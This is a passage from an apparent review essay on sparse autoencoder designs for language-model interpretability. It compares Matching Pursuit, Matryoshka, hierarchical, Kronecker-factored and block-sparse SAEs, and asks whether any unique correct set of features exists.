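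A sequential encoder can reconstruct activations quite well with meaningless features, especially when it has many features relative to the number of dimensions. Suppose we ran 25 steps of Matching Pursuit on a random activation, using 4,096 random directions that represent nothing. In 256 dimensions, the best match among so many directions is fairly close at every step, and by a rough calculation the 25 steps together would explain over half of the activation's squared length. In 1,536 dimensions, they would explain less than a fifth.

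The benchmark is a fair test of MP-SAE's claims about hierarchy, because parents and children have nearly orthogonal directions and siblings are never active together, as in the tree of 20 concepts where MP-SAE did so well. But siblings are nearly orthogonal too, which makes it a poor test of the claim about overlap. The average overlap between a concept and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15, as expected by chance. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many features as there were concepts, which encourages hedging in every design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that a real SAE is always narrower than the model's set of concepts. Testing whether MP-SAE's advantage in the small tree persists under superposition would require a version of the benchmark with overlapping siblings.

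### Results on Gemma

Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained three MP-SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 32,000 features, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at average L0 values of 85 and 265. The MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction at both values. None of their features were permanently inactive, although they had no auxiliary term to prevent it.

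They did worse than both shallow designs at sparse probing, in which a simple classifier detects a concept from only one or 16 features. They also had much more absorption, even though *From Flat to Hierarchical* had presented the method partly as a way to handle hierarchies. Chanin suggests that both results have the same cause, since absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with a given number of active features, and a more flexible encoder can exploit it better.

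The post is not rigorous, by its own description, and its results come from a single SAE for each setting. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a later audit, compared several popular scores with how well SAEs had recovered the synthetic concepts of SynthSAEBench. It trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these concepts, including seven MP-SAEs. For concepts that the SAEs could be expected to learn at least in part, sparse probing agreed fairly well with the average cosine between features and concepts, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. Repeating the larger probing test on one Gemma SAE with different random seeds changed its accuracy by only about 0.002. The post's poor probing results are therefore probably real, but the audit didn't cover the absorption score, so that evidence is less secure.

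(The audit also affects the case for penalising overlap. It found that the score for removing spurious correlations, on which OrtSAE and C2R both made gains, ranked an SAE with perfect features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.)

The step limit may explain why the Gemma results differ from those on the small tree. In the tree experiment, the MP-SAE could continue until there was almost nothing left to explain. On Gemma, one version had exactly 85 steps, and the other two stopped at a looser error threshold or after a few hundred steps. An SAE that has to leave part of the activation unexplained benefits from features that explain several concepts at once. Superposition could also explain the difference, since the tree had none. Nobody has yet tested these explanations separately by running the tree experiment with a strict step limit, or with more concepts than dimensions.

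Chanin is an author of all three critical studies, though they use different kinds of data and measures. The benchmark and the code are public, so other researchers can check the results.

### The cost of going one at a time

Each step of Matching Pursuit scores the whole dictionary again, which takes as much computation as encoding the activation once with a shallow SAE. The steps also have to run in order, so they can't take full advantage of a graphics processor's ability to work in parallel. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, a shallow SAE took about two hours to train on one Nvidia H100, and the MP-SAEs took roughly a day. Without a limit on the number of steps or a threshold for stopping, training could take over 100 hours. The version with exactly 85 steps per token trained more than three times as fast as the one with a variable number of steps, and reconstructed slightly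 better.

An implementation could, in principle, avoid some of this computation. When the encoder subtracts a feature, every other feature's score changes by the subtracted feature's activation times the overlap between the two. The implementation could look up these overlaps in a table, DᵀD, instead of scoring the dictionary again. For 32,768 features, the table would have about a billion entries and would need updating as the dictionary changed during training.

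### Other iterative encoders

Like Matching Pursuit, ISTA is a classical algorithm that uses a residual, but it adjusts all the activations together. Starting from a code, it repeatedly computes the residual, scores every feature against it, adds a fraction of each score to that feature's activation, and applies a threshold. LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010, trains the parameters of these steps so that a few repetitions are enough.

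Unlike the signed form of Matching Pursuit, this method easily lowers activations that are too high. For the same activation as before, the one-pass code is (1.3, 1.1) and the residual is (−0.66, −0.48). The features score −0.66 and −0.78 against this residual. Adding half of each score changes the code to (0.97, 0.71) and reduces the error from 0.82 to 0.19. This error is lower than after two steps of Matching Pursuit, and the code is closer to the correct (1, 0.5).

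In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, an AI agent tried to raise the scores on SynthSAEBench. Its best SAE combined a Matryoshka design, a LISTA encoder and several changes to training. This raised the F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the supervised classifiers, and the average cosine similarity between features and concepts from 0.78 to 0.84. A few refinement steps helped, but with more than three, the SAE matched the concepts less well even though it explained more variance, much as MP-SAE had. The agent worked on a single synthetic model, so it may have tuned the design to that model's peculiarities. On real language models, a step size that had worked on the benchmark seemed to break the SAE, and the effect of smaller step sizes was hard to distinguish from noise.

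A reader of that post reported an even higher F1, 0.989, from a simpler correction. The encoder processes the activation in one pass as usual, then tests each active feature by adding its contribution back to the residual. If the feature doesn't match the result well enough, the encoder switches it off. Suppose the second concept is present alone and the tied encoder gives (0.6, 1). The residual is −0.6 d₁, and adding back the first feature's contribution leaves zero, so the encoder drops that feature, leaving the correct code, (0, 1). This removes a false activation caused by overlap and takes about one extra pass, but the reader hadn't tested it on a language model.

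## Should related features be learned as structured families?

Building families into an SAE usually reduces absorption, and on synthetic data it greatly improves the recovery of concepts that need more than one dimension. It also changes the question of angles between features, because the unit the SAE learns may be a group of directions instead of a single one. The main drawback is that researchers must choose the shape of the families before training.

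An ordinary SAE's flat list of features doesn't show which ones belong together. Ivanov and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues, who had to remove 2,538 SAE features to make the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B refuse requests, while other features became active as backups. Ivanov and colleagues think such behaviour depends on groups of features. The result could also mean that feature splitting had scattered a few concepts over many features.

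### Every sparsifier assumes a geometry

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an ordinary SAE also has built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. Its sparsifier turns the encoder's scores into the nearest code that satisfies certain rules, such as TopK's limit on the number of active features.

A sparse autoencoder's activation function determines where each feature can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest. A TopK feature fires where its score is among the k highest, which works best for concepts that differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of features on every input, however many dimensions the concept has.

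To relax both assumptions, Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE. It compares the activation x with a learned point wᵢ for each feature:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax finds the nearest code whose entries are non-negative and add up to one. Features whose points are close to the activation share this total, and the others get zero.

The main experiment on SpaDE used clusters of points in two dimensions, some close to the origin and others further out. No straight line could separate the inner clusters from the rest. On one inner cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 score of at most 0.5, although they reached 1 on an outer cluster. SpaDE reached 1 on both. In a second experiment, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while SpaDE could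 use more features for clusters with more dimensions. SpaDE's features also best matched single classes in DINOv2 activations for ten classes of images.

Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mutually exclusive concepts. That limitation matters a lot for language models, where many concepts are present at once. Suppose SpaDE has points at (1, 0) and (0, 1), one for each of two concepts. An input with both concepts at full strength, (1, 1), is equally far from the two points, so its code is (0.5, 0.5). An input with both at half strength gets the same code. SpaDE could tell them apart only with further features, such as one for the combination. I therefore find the general argument more convincing than the case for replacing standard SAEs with SpaDE.

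### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs build in the assumption that some concepts are more general than others. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require the first m of them to reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of m. The loss is

Σₘ ‖x − D₁:ₘz₁:ₘ − c‖² + αA

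where D₁:ₘ and z₁:ₘ are the first m directions and their activations. For Gemma 2 2B, the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder computes one code, and each reconstruction uses the part of it that belongs to its own dictionary.

The "animal" and "dog" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "animal" at (1, 0) but no feature for dogs. If a later "whole dog" feature absorbs "animal", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing of the dog at (1, 1), so its squared error is 2. If "animal" still fires, the error is 1. Absorption uses one fewer active feature, but it now makes the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse.

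Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on a synthetic tree of concepts in 20 dimensions. The standard SAE's parent features stopped firing when their children were present, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered nearly the correct directions and activations. Training helped the Matryoshka SAE by adjusting its sparsity to match the true average of 1.23 active concepts, but nobody knows that average for a language model.

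They also found a clear example in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "her" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept the general feature intact and still learned separate ones for "Lily" and "Sue".

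On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features active on average, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

At higher L0, replacing the activations with either SAE's reconstructions had a similar effect on the language model's predictions. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka's scores mostly improved or stayed the same, while those of other designs often got worse. Other groups also found low absorption in Matryoshka SAEs when comparing them with OrtSAE, so this result is fairly secure.

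The protection works only between groups, though. If "animal" and "whole dog" are both in the last group, every reconstruction includes either both or neither, so the nested loss does nothing to keep "animal" active on dogs. That group has 34,816 features, more than half the dictionary. Drawing new values of m at each training step would separate nearly all pairs some of the time. Bussmann and colleagues tried this, but the fixed sizes gave slightly better scores on Gemma.

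The narrow inner dictionaries can also cause hedging. In the earlier example, where 20% of animals were dogs, a lone "animal" feature tilted to (1, 0.24). If we again ignore the offset, and also ignore sparsity, the tilt with five equally weighted reconstructions would fall to about 0.05 if only the smallest dictionary lacks a dog feature, and to 0.19 if only the largest has one. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight would reduce the tilt but also weaken the protection against absorption.

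Hedging may explain why Matryoshka SAEs gave orthogonal siblings negative overlaps on the synthetic tree in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. If the "animal" feature includes a little of both "dog" and "cat", the "dog" feature has to subtract the unwanted cat component, and vice versa. Tilting "animal" by 0.1 towards each is enough to give the "dog" and "cat" features an overlap of about −0.23.

The best reply to this objection is that Matryoshka SAEs still matched known concepts better than the other standard designs on SynthSAEBench, where every SAE had too few features. Some hedging seems acceptable if it comes with much less absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear at different levels of sparsity, which is another reason for caution.

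### A small dictionary under each feature

A Matryoshka SAE orders features from general to specific but doesn't record that "dog" belongs under "animal". Muchane and colleagues build this relation into the architecture of their hierarchical SAE. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when that feature is active:

x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx)), with the sum running over the k active top-level features

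The matrix Vⱼ maps the activation to a space of four or eight dimensions. The small SAE activates one of 16 or 64 sub-features in that space, and Uⱼ maps the result back to the original space. For example, one top-level feature for marriage has sub-features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The training loss also includes a tenth of the error from the top-level features alone, so that these features do more than switch on their sub-features.

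The design is based on the idea that the representation of "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The corgi sub-feature can fire only when its parent "dog" feature does, so it can't absorb its parent. But one top-level feature could still absorb another, for example by learning "whole corgi" and making "dog" unnecessary.

Muchane and colleagues trained the hierarchical SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. They report that a version with 64 sub-features per parent reconstructed activations as well as a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. Absorption was lower and grew more slowly as the dictionary got wider.

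The reconstruction result is less surprising than it sounds, because the hierarchical SAE could use up to 64 terms per token while the standard SAE used 32. Both had 32 active features per token, but each feature in the hierarchical SAE could add a sub-feature. A standard SAE with a higher L0 would be a stricter comparison.

Another test looked for duplicate features in different languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight most active features on the last token of each version. From their figures, we can work out how many of the eight were the same:

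| Languages | Standard SAE | Hierarchical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| English and German | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| French and Spanish | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The improvement is modest, and some of it may come from moving the differences between languages into the sub-features, as a hierarchy is meant to do.

### Features made from two components

KronSAE puts the family structure in the encoder. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the features into groups called heads. Each head computes m scores of one kind, uᵢ, and n scores of another, vⱼ. Every pair of scores then makes a feature:

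zᵢⱼ = √(uᵢvⱼ) if both scores are positive, and 0 otherwise

If the scores are 4 and 1, the feature's activation is 2. If either score is negative, the feature is off. TopK then selects from all these features as usual. With m = n = 4, a head gets 16 features from eight scores, so the encoder needs only half the usual number of vectors.

One component in the SAE responds to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual concepts. It combines with a second component, for geographical descriptions, to give a feature for regional directions. It also combines with another component, for spiritual concepts and the word "as", to give a feature for spirituality. The components are often hard to interpret on their own, but the features they produce are more specific.

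Kurochkin and colleagues tested KronSAE on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. It could cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. At an L0 of 32, KronSAE's encoder raised explained variance from 0.809 to 0.814 with TopK, but lowered it from 0.813 to 0.790 with JumpReLU. On Gemma, KronSAE tended to have less absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE and about as much splitting.

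A comparison with an ordinary TopK SAE suggests that the heads group related features. When two TopK features often fired together, the KronSAE features that best matched them shared a head far more often than expected by chance. Features that share one component also start with related directions, because Kurochkin and colleagues initialise each decoder direction as the sum of its two component vectors. If the component vectors are orthogonal and equally long, these features begin training with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

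But KronSAE also requires every feature to combine one component from each of two sets. Suppose one set detects "red" and "blue", and the other detects "square" and "circle". The head then has features for the four combinations and none for "red" alone. It can represent "red" only if some component in the second set fires on nearly everything. The components have no decoder directions of their own, so we can't add or remove redness with a single component either. KronSAE suits concepts that are intersections of simpler ones, but it doesn't show which concepts have that structure.

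### Blocks of directions

Trees and combinations still end in single directions. The days of the week are harder to fit into this scheme if the network represents them as positions in a plane. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how quickly the number of features grows when an SAE uses fewer active features than a concept has dimensions. For a concept with d dimensions, k active features and an error of at most ε, the number needed is at least proportional to

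(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

If only one feature is active at a time, halving the error on a full circle takes twice as many features. Activations can't be negative, so the features' directions have to cover the whole circle, and an error of at most 10% takes 32 of them. For a sphere in three dimensions, halving the error takes four times as many features.

Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on the circle exactly, with at most two features active at once. Adding more directions still lowers the L1 penalty. A point halfway between two of the directions needs both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2, while a new feature pointing straight at it would reduce the penalty to 1. The same incentive produced "red square", but here it splits a concept that may have no natural parts.

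Block-sparse designs avoid this by applying sparsity to whole groups of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write the reconstruction as

x̂ = Σ D_g z_g, with the sum running over the active blocks g

D_g contains a few directions, often two to four, and z_g gives the position in the space they span. The sparsifier uses only the length of z_g, so it selects a block as a whole. The coordinates inside the block can take any value, including negative ones. z_g has the same length at every point on a circle of radius 1, so there is no reason to add directions for particular points.

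The angle between directions in a block no longer means much, because we could rotate them within their shared space and get the same block. "Monday" and "Tuesday" become two positions in that space, and the network's activations determine the angle between them. The SAE can represent any angle without learning a separate feature for each day.

Fel and colleagues built three versions:

- The vanilla version has a separate encoder and keeps the k longest blocks.
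- The Grassmannian version uses the decoder's directions as its encoder, makes the directions in each block orthogonal and applies one learned gain to all the scores.
- The Group Lasso version has a separate encoder, shortens every block by a fixed amount, removes blocks that reach zero and penalises the sum of the lengths.

The block designs were tested on sums of known shapes, such as circles, spheres and single directions. Each shape was matched with the block that best predicted its presence. These blocks explained 93–97% of the shapes' variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The data fit the block designs' assumptions exactly, and some of the gap may come from the scoring. Matching each shape with one unit favours blocks, because a single direction can explain at most half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle.

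On the vision model DINOv3, all three versions gave a more compact description of the activations than SAEs with single directions. Fel and colleagues found that the curve-detector neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, all read from one continuous set of curve orientations. Researchers had previously treated these neurons as separate detectors.

For language models, the most relevant results are Dalili and Mahdavi's on their own block design, SASA. They report less absorption than in standard SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also report that, at a matched budget on GPT-2, SASA predicts the members of concept families better from a few coordinates but has worse reconstruction. In Mistral 7B, one SASA group contained all twelve months in calendar order. Among the units they selected for responding to month names, the top two of eight groups accounted for 67% of the total, compared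 with 28% for the top 12 of 77 ordinary features. The response to months is therefore concentrated in fewer units with SASA, but it is still spread over more than one group.

Grouping features into blocks still leaves the problem of orthogonality between families. SASA's theory assumes that directions in different blocks barely overlap. With 32 active blocks, the overlap limit is 0.016, the same as in the one-pass guarantee for 32 active features, and real SAEs are just as unlikely to meet it. The Grassmannian encoder is also tied and has only a single gain to correct for cross-talk, so training could push apart blocks that often fire together.

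### Finding families after training

An ordinary SAE may already represent a multi-dimensional concept across several features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts that vary smoothly over a curved set of points, called a manifold. They distinguish two main ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small set of features that fire together on every point, or tile it with features that each cover a small region.

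They tested this on sums of known manifolds in 128 dimensions, using SAEs with 512 features. Capture worked best with about four active features. With fewer, the SAE broke the manifolds into unrelated pieces, and with more, many redundant features fired at each point, which they call dilution. They report that SAEs usually mix capture and tiling, so the manifold is rarely visible in any single feature.

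Bhalla and colleagues recover the families by fitting an Ising model to the pattern of active features. The model gives each pair of features a coupling that is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for other features. Features that capture a manifold have positive couplings, while features that tile it can have strongly negative ones. On the synthetic data, the recovered families matched the true manifolds and reproduced their shapes.

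This method could find a family of weekday features even though no two of them ever fire together, and it doesn't require choosing the families before training. Bhalla and colleagues argue that grouping features by the similarity of their directions can miss such families. They still consider this method an unreliable substitute for better SAEs, because many features respond to several regions or several concepts at once.

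### What the researcher has to choose

The designs that build in families during training fix different parts of the answer:

| Design | Chosen before training | Relations it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Sizes of the nested dictionaries | General features come before specific ones |
| Hierarchical SAE | Two levels and the number of sub-features | Each sub-feature has one parent |
| KronSAE | Number of components of each kind per head | Each feature combines two components |
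| Block-sparse | Largest number of dimensions per block | Each concept has a position in one block |

Real concepts can break all of these rules. "Animal", "dog" and "corgi" need three levels, and "python" belongs under both snakes and programming languages. The hierarchical SAE can use two top-level features for "python", but it can't represent a sub-feature as having two parents.

Two methods partly address the problem of choosing a block's size. SASA penalises the sum of each block's singular values, which removes directions that contribute little, so the researcher chooses only an upper limit on the number of dimensions. Fel and colleagues compare block sizes by how compactly they describe the activations, counting the information needed to specify both the active blocks and their coordinates. This keeps the comparison from automatically favouring the largest blocks, as it would if reconstruction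 were the only criterion.

### When a block mixes concepts

A more serious objection is that a block may combine unrelated concepts. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) assumes that each concept has its own low-dimensional space, but training finds spaces that reconstruct activations well, and these need not each match one concept. If the corpus contains many French football reports, putting "French text" and "football" in one block would let the SAE represent both while using only one of its k active blocks. This is feature composition again, and it is harder to notice because we expect a block to contain several directions.

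*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) gives examples from image models. In one selected group from an ordinary block-sparse SAE, the strongest responses came from unrelated parts of six images, and none of three checks confirmed a common meaning. A group trained with guidance about objects responded to baseball gloves in all six images. These examples were chosen to show the benefit of the guided method, so they can't be used to estimate how common mixed blocks are.

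Measuring description length gives some protection against merging separate concepts into one block. If two concepts rarely occur together, a shared block records two coordinates where one would do. This protection is much weaker for concepts that often occur together, which are the ones that a limit on active blocks encourages an SAE to merge.

We can also examine the positions inside a block. If the block can be rotated so that its coordinates vary independently, or so that only one is non-zero at a time, it probably contains separate concepts. A ring or another shape that no rotation can separate this way is better evidence for a single multi-dimensional concept. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses that shape. Bhalla and colleagues intervened on Llama 3.1 8B by moving activations from the average for one day to the average for the next, and the probabilities of related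 answers changed smoothly. They used labelled examples to find the path between the days, so the experiment is stronger evidence that such structures exist than that an SAE can find them unaided.

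## Is there one correct set of features to recover?

People who ask whether features should be orthogonal may want to know whether the network's own directions are orthogonal, or which kind of dictionary is more useful. The first question has a definite answer only if there is a correct set of directions. Nobody has shown that a single correct set exists for all of a network's concepts, and SAEs don't converge on one, though there may well be a correct direction for a concept that we define in advance.

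### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. If training reliably found one correct set of features, every SAE would learn that set.

They matched the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their features. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42%.

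Random directions would practically never reach a cosine of 0.7, so the shared features reflect something real in the activations. But some features remain unmatched even when more SAEs are trained. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. For example, one feature fired on words common in legal documents, and a language model given its description could predict where it fired with 91% accuracy. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.27 with it and fired on punctuation and connecting words.

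Agreement depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added features or let more of them be active, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the training loss.

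Two SAEs can also have no features in common while describing the same structure equally well. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on a circle. Turning all three by 60 degrees gives a second set that can do the same, but no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the other, so two SAEs that learned these sets would share no features by the 0.7 rule. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2026 preprint by Gerasimov and colleagues, *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*, whose title suggests that they found something similar in practice.

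(Agreement can be misleading too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so matches between those SAEs may partly come from their starting weights.)

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness by "stitching", moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error.

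In a comparison of two SAEs on GPT-2 small, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features had a cosine below 0.7 with every one of the smaller SAE's 768 features. Adding these features to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error, which means it had missed some information. For example, one of them fires on "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding a feature that already had a close match tended to increase the error, because both features then added the same information to the reconstruction.

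To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of another GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 features to represent each direction. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, words that start with E and a few other things. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

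The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. It could have explained only about 10% of the variance in random directions, so the shared structure is real. Still, the unexplained 45% may include much of what is specific to each feature, such as whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

These results and the seed study don't rule out a correct set of features. If one exists, a small SAE would still miss part of it, composition would still produce features that break down further, and training could still end in different local minima. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) built synthetic activations from 1,000 known concepts in 768 dimensions, with about ten active at a time. A TopK SAE with 16,000 features recovered 85% of the concepts with a cosine similarity above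 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, but the test used encoder vectors, which can differ from a concept's direction even when the decoder is right.

### What would make the answer unique?

Identifiability theory studies when data allow only one answer. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates finding the codes for a known dictionary from finding the dictionary itself.

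Codes can be ambiguous even with a known dictionary. If it contains "red", "square" and "red square", the activation (1, 1) has the code (1, 1, 0) and also the code (0, 0, 1.41). A standard condition that rules this out is the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here δ is less than one, and the condition must hold for every code z with at most 2k active features, including codes with negative entries. It ensures that two different codes with k active features can't give the same activation. For two features with an overlap of ρ, the smallest possible δ is |ρ|, so an overlap of 0.6 does not by itself make the code ambiguous. With "red square" in the dictionary, the code (1, 1, −1.41) gives an activation of zero, so no δ below one satisfies the condition. Uniqueness fails when a few features can reproduce another, and low overlap is sufficient but not necessary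 to prevent this.

Language-model activations may well contain enough information to determine the codes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that, for a million concepts with 100 active at a time, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout needs about 20,000. These estimates leave out constant factors, but many models have about 4,096 dimensions, which is well above the first estimate and far below the second.

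Finding the dictionary is harder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a method that searches for each code on synthetic data with new combinations of concepts. Given the true dictionary, the method recovered the concepts almost perfectly. With an SAE's dictionary it fell short of that, because the learned directions were substantially wrong.

Tang and colleagues prove that an SAE with more features than there are concepts can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the concepts. Suppose the concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A tied ReLU encoder with these three features reconstructs every mixture of the concepts exactly and never activates more than two features at once. An L1 penalty would be lower for the true directions when one concept occurs alone at strength 1, since their activations sum to 1 instead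 of 1.41. When both concepts are present at strength 1, the penalty is lower for the wrong directions, whose activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2.

This is why uniqueness theorems restrict how concepts occur together. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove unique recovery for a tied SAE without a bias if three things are true:

- Concepts are so rare that an input almost never contains more than one.
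- They occur independently of one another.
- No two of their directions have a positive overlap.

Language models probably violate all of these conditions. SAEs trained on them typically use dozens of features per token, and related concepts occur together. The third condition also limits the number of concepts, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with one another. For Gemma 2 2B, the limit is 4,608 concepts. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a theorem for inputs with several active features, but the theorem requires the directions to be almost orthogonal.

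*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives more realistic conditions because they cover only combinations of features that actually occur. The SAE must reconstruct accurately, the data must be plentiful, and the features active on any two inputs must together satisfy the restricted isometry property. Features must also occur in varied enough combinations that no two always appear together. A strict hierarchy does not meet this last condition, because every input with "dog" also has "animal". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two concepts always occur together, reconstruction can't reliably separate them without further assumptions.

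None of these theorems shows whether a network's concepts are orthogonal, because those that need near-orthogonality assume it. Ivanov and colleagues describe a more general result from Klindt and colleagues (2025) that a classifier's representations recover the underlying concepts up to an invertible linear transformation. Such a transformation can change right angles to almost any other angle, so this result doesn't show whether the concepts are orthogonal either.

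For pairs such as "animal" and "dog", the angle also depends on whether we define the specific concept to include the general one. Both definitions describe the same activations, so we can't determine which is right by measuring them. Once we have chosen a definition, we can measure the angle.

### Judging a dictionary by its use

There may be no single correct dictionary, so we can ask instead which one works best for a given task. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes, and Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

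In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) put this into practice with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". For each name in each role, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average over sentences with that name in that role. The results formed a supervised dictionary, which they used to edit names inside the model. Some SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence allowed edits about as effective as the supervised ones. An SAE can pass this test without having learned the same directions, but we need to know the relevant attributes in advance. That makes the test less helpful for finding unknown concepts, which is what Peng and colleagues think SAEs are best for.

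Overlap is most likely to cause trouble in steering, where we add a feature's direction to the activation to strengthen its concept. With the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), adding 5d₁ raises the activation's dot product with d₂ by 3. A later layer that detects the second concept with d₂ would respond to this increase, but one that uses (0, 1.25), which is orthogonal to d₁, would not.

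How overlap between features affects removing one of them depends on the removal method. If x = d₁ + d₂, subtracting d₁ leaves d₂ intact, whatever the overlap. Removing everything along d₁ leaves (0, 0.8), whose dot product with d₂ is 0.64 instead of 1. Subtracting d₁ scaled by the tied encoder's inflated activation, 1.6, leaves the same vector. So a dictionary with overlapping features can still allow one feature to be removed without altering the others, if its codes are accurate.

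To detect a concept, we only need a feature that scores higher when the concept is present than when it is absent. A "Monday" feature that scores 1 on Monday and 0.62 on Tuesday works well as a detector with a threshold of 0.8. Absorption harms detection more, because no threshold helps if the feature doesn't activate when the concept is present.

Little direct evidence supports these predictions. OrtSAE's results on editing and removal were mixed, and the name-swapping experiment that favoured lower overlap used a language model trained to work with its SAE.

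Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that searching for codes with a learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs at detection on all eight Gemma 2 2B datasets they tried. This suggests that better dictionaries and codes help, but it isn't evidence that the angles between features matter. A cleaner test would vary the overlap between features while keeping absorption and reconstruction the same, and nobody seems to have done this.

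### The case for stability

Nelson and colleagues think usefulness is too low a standard. They call agreement between training runs a "bare minimum", because features that change from run to run are a poor basis for explaining how a model works. If a researcher explains a model's behaviour with ten features, and an SAE trained with another seed would have produced different ones, the explanation may reflect the SAE more than the model.

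I think this objection is strongest against claims that something is absent. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. If each SAE misses interpretable features that an SAE trained with another seed learns, failing to find a feature for deception is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. A claim that a particular direction affects the model's answers is safer, because we can test it by intervening on the model, regardless of which seed produced the direction.

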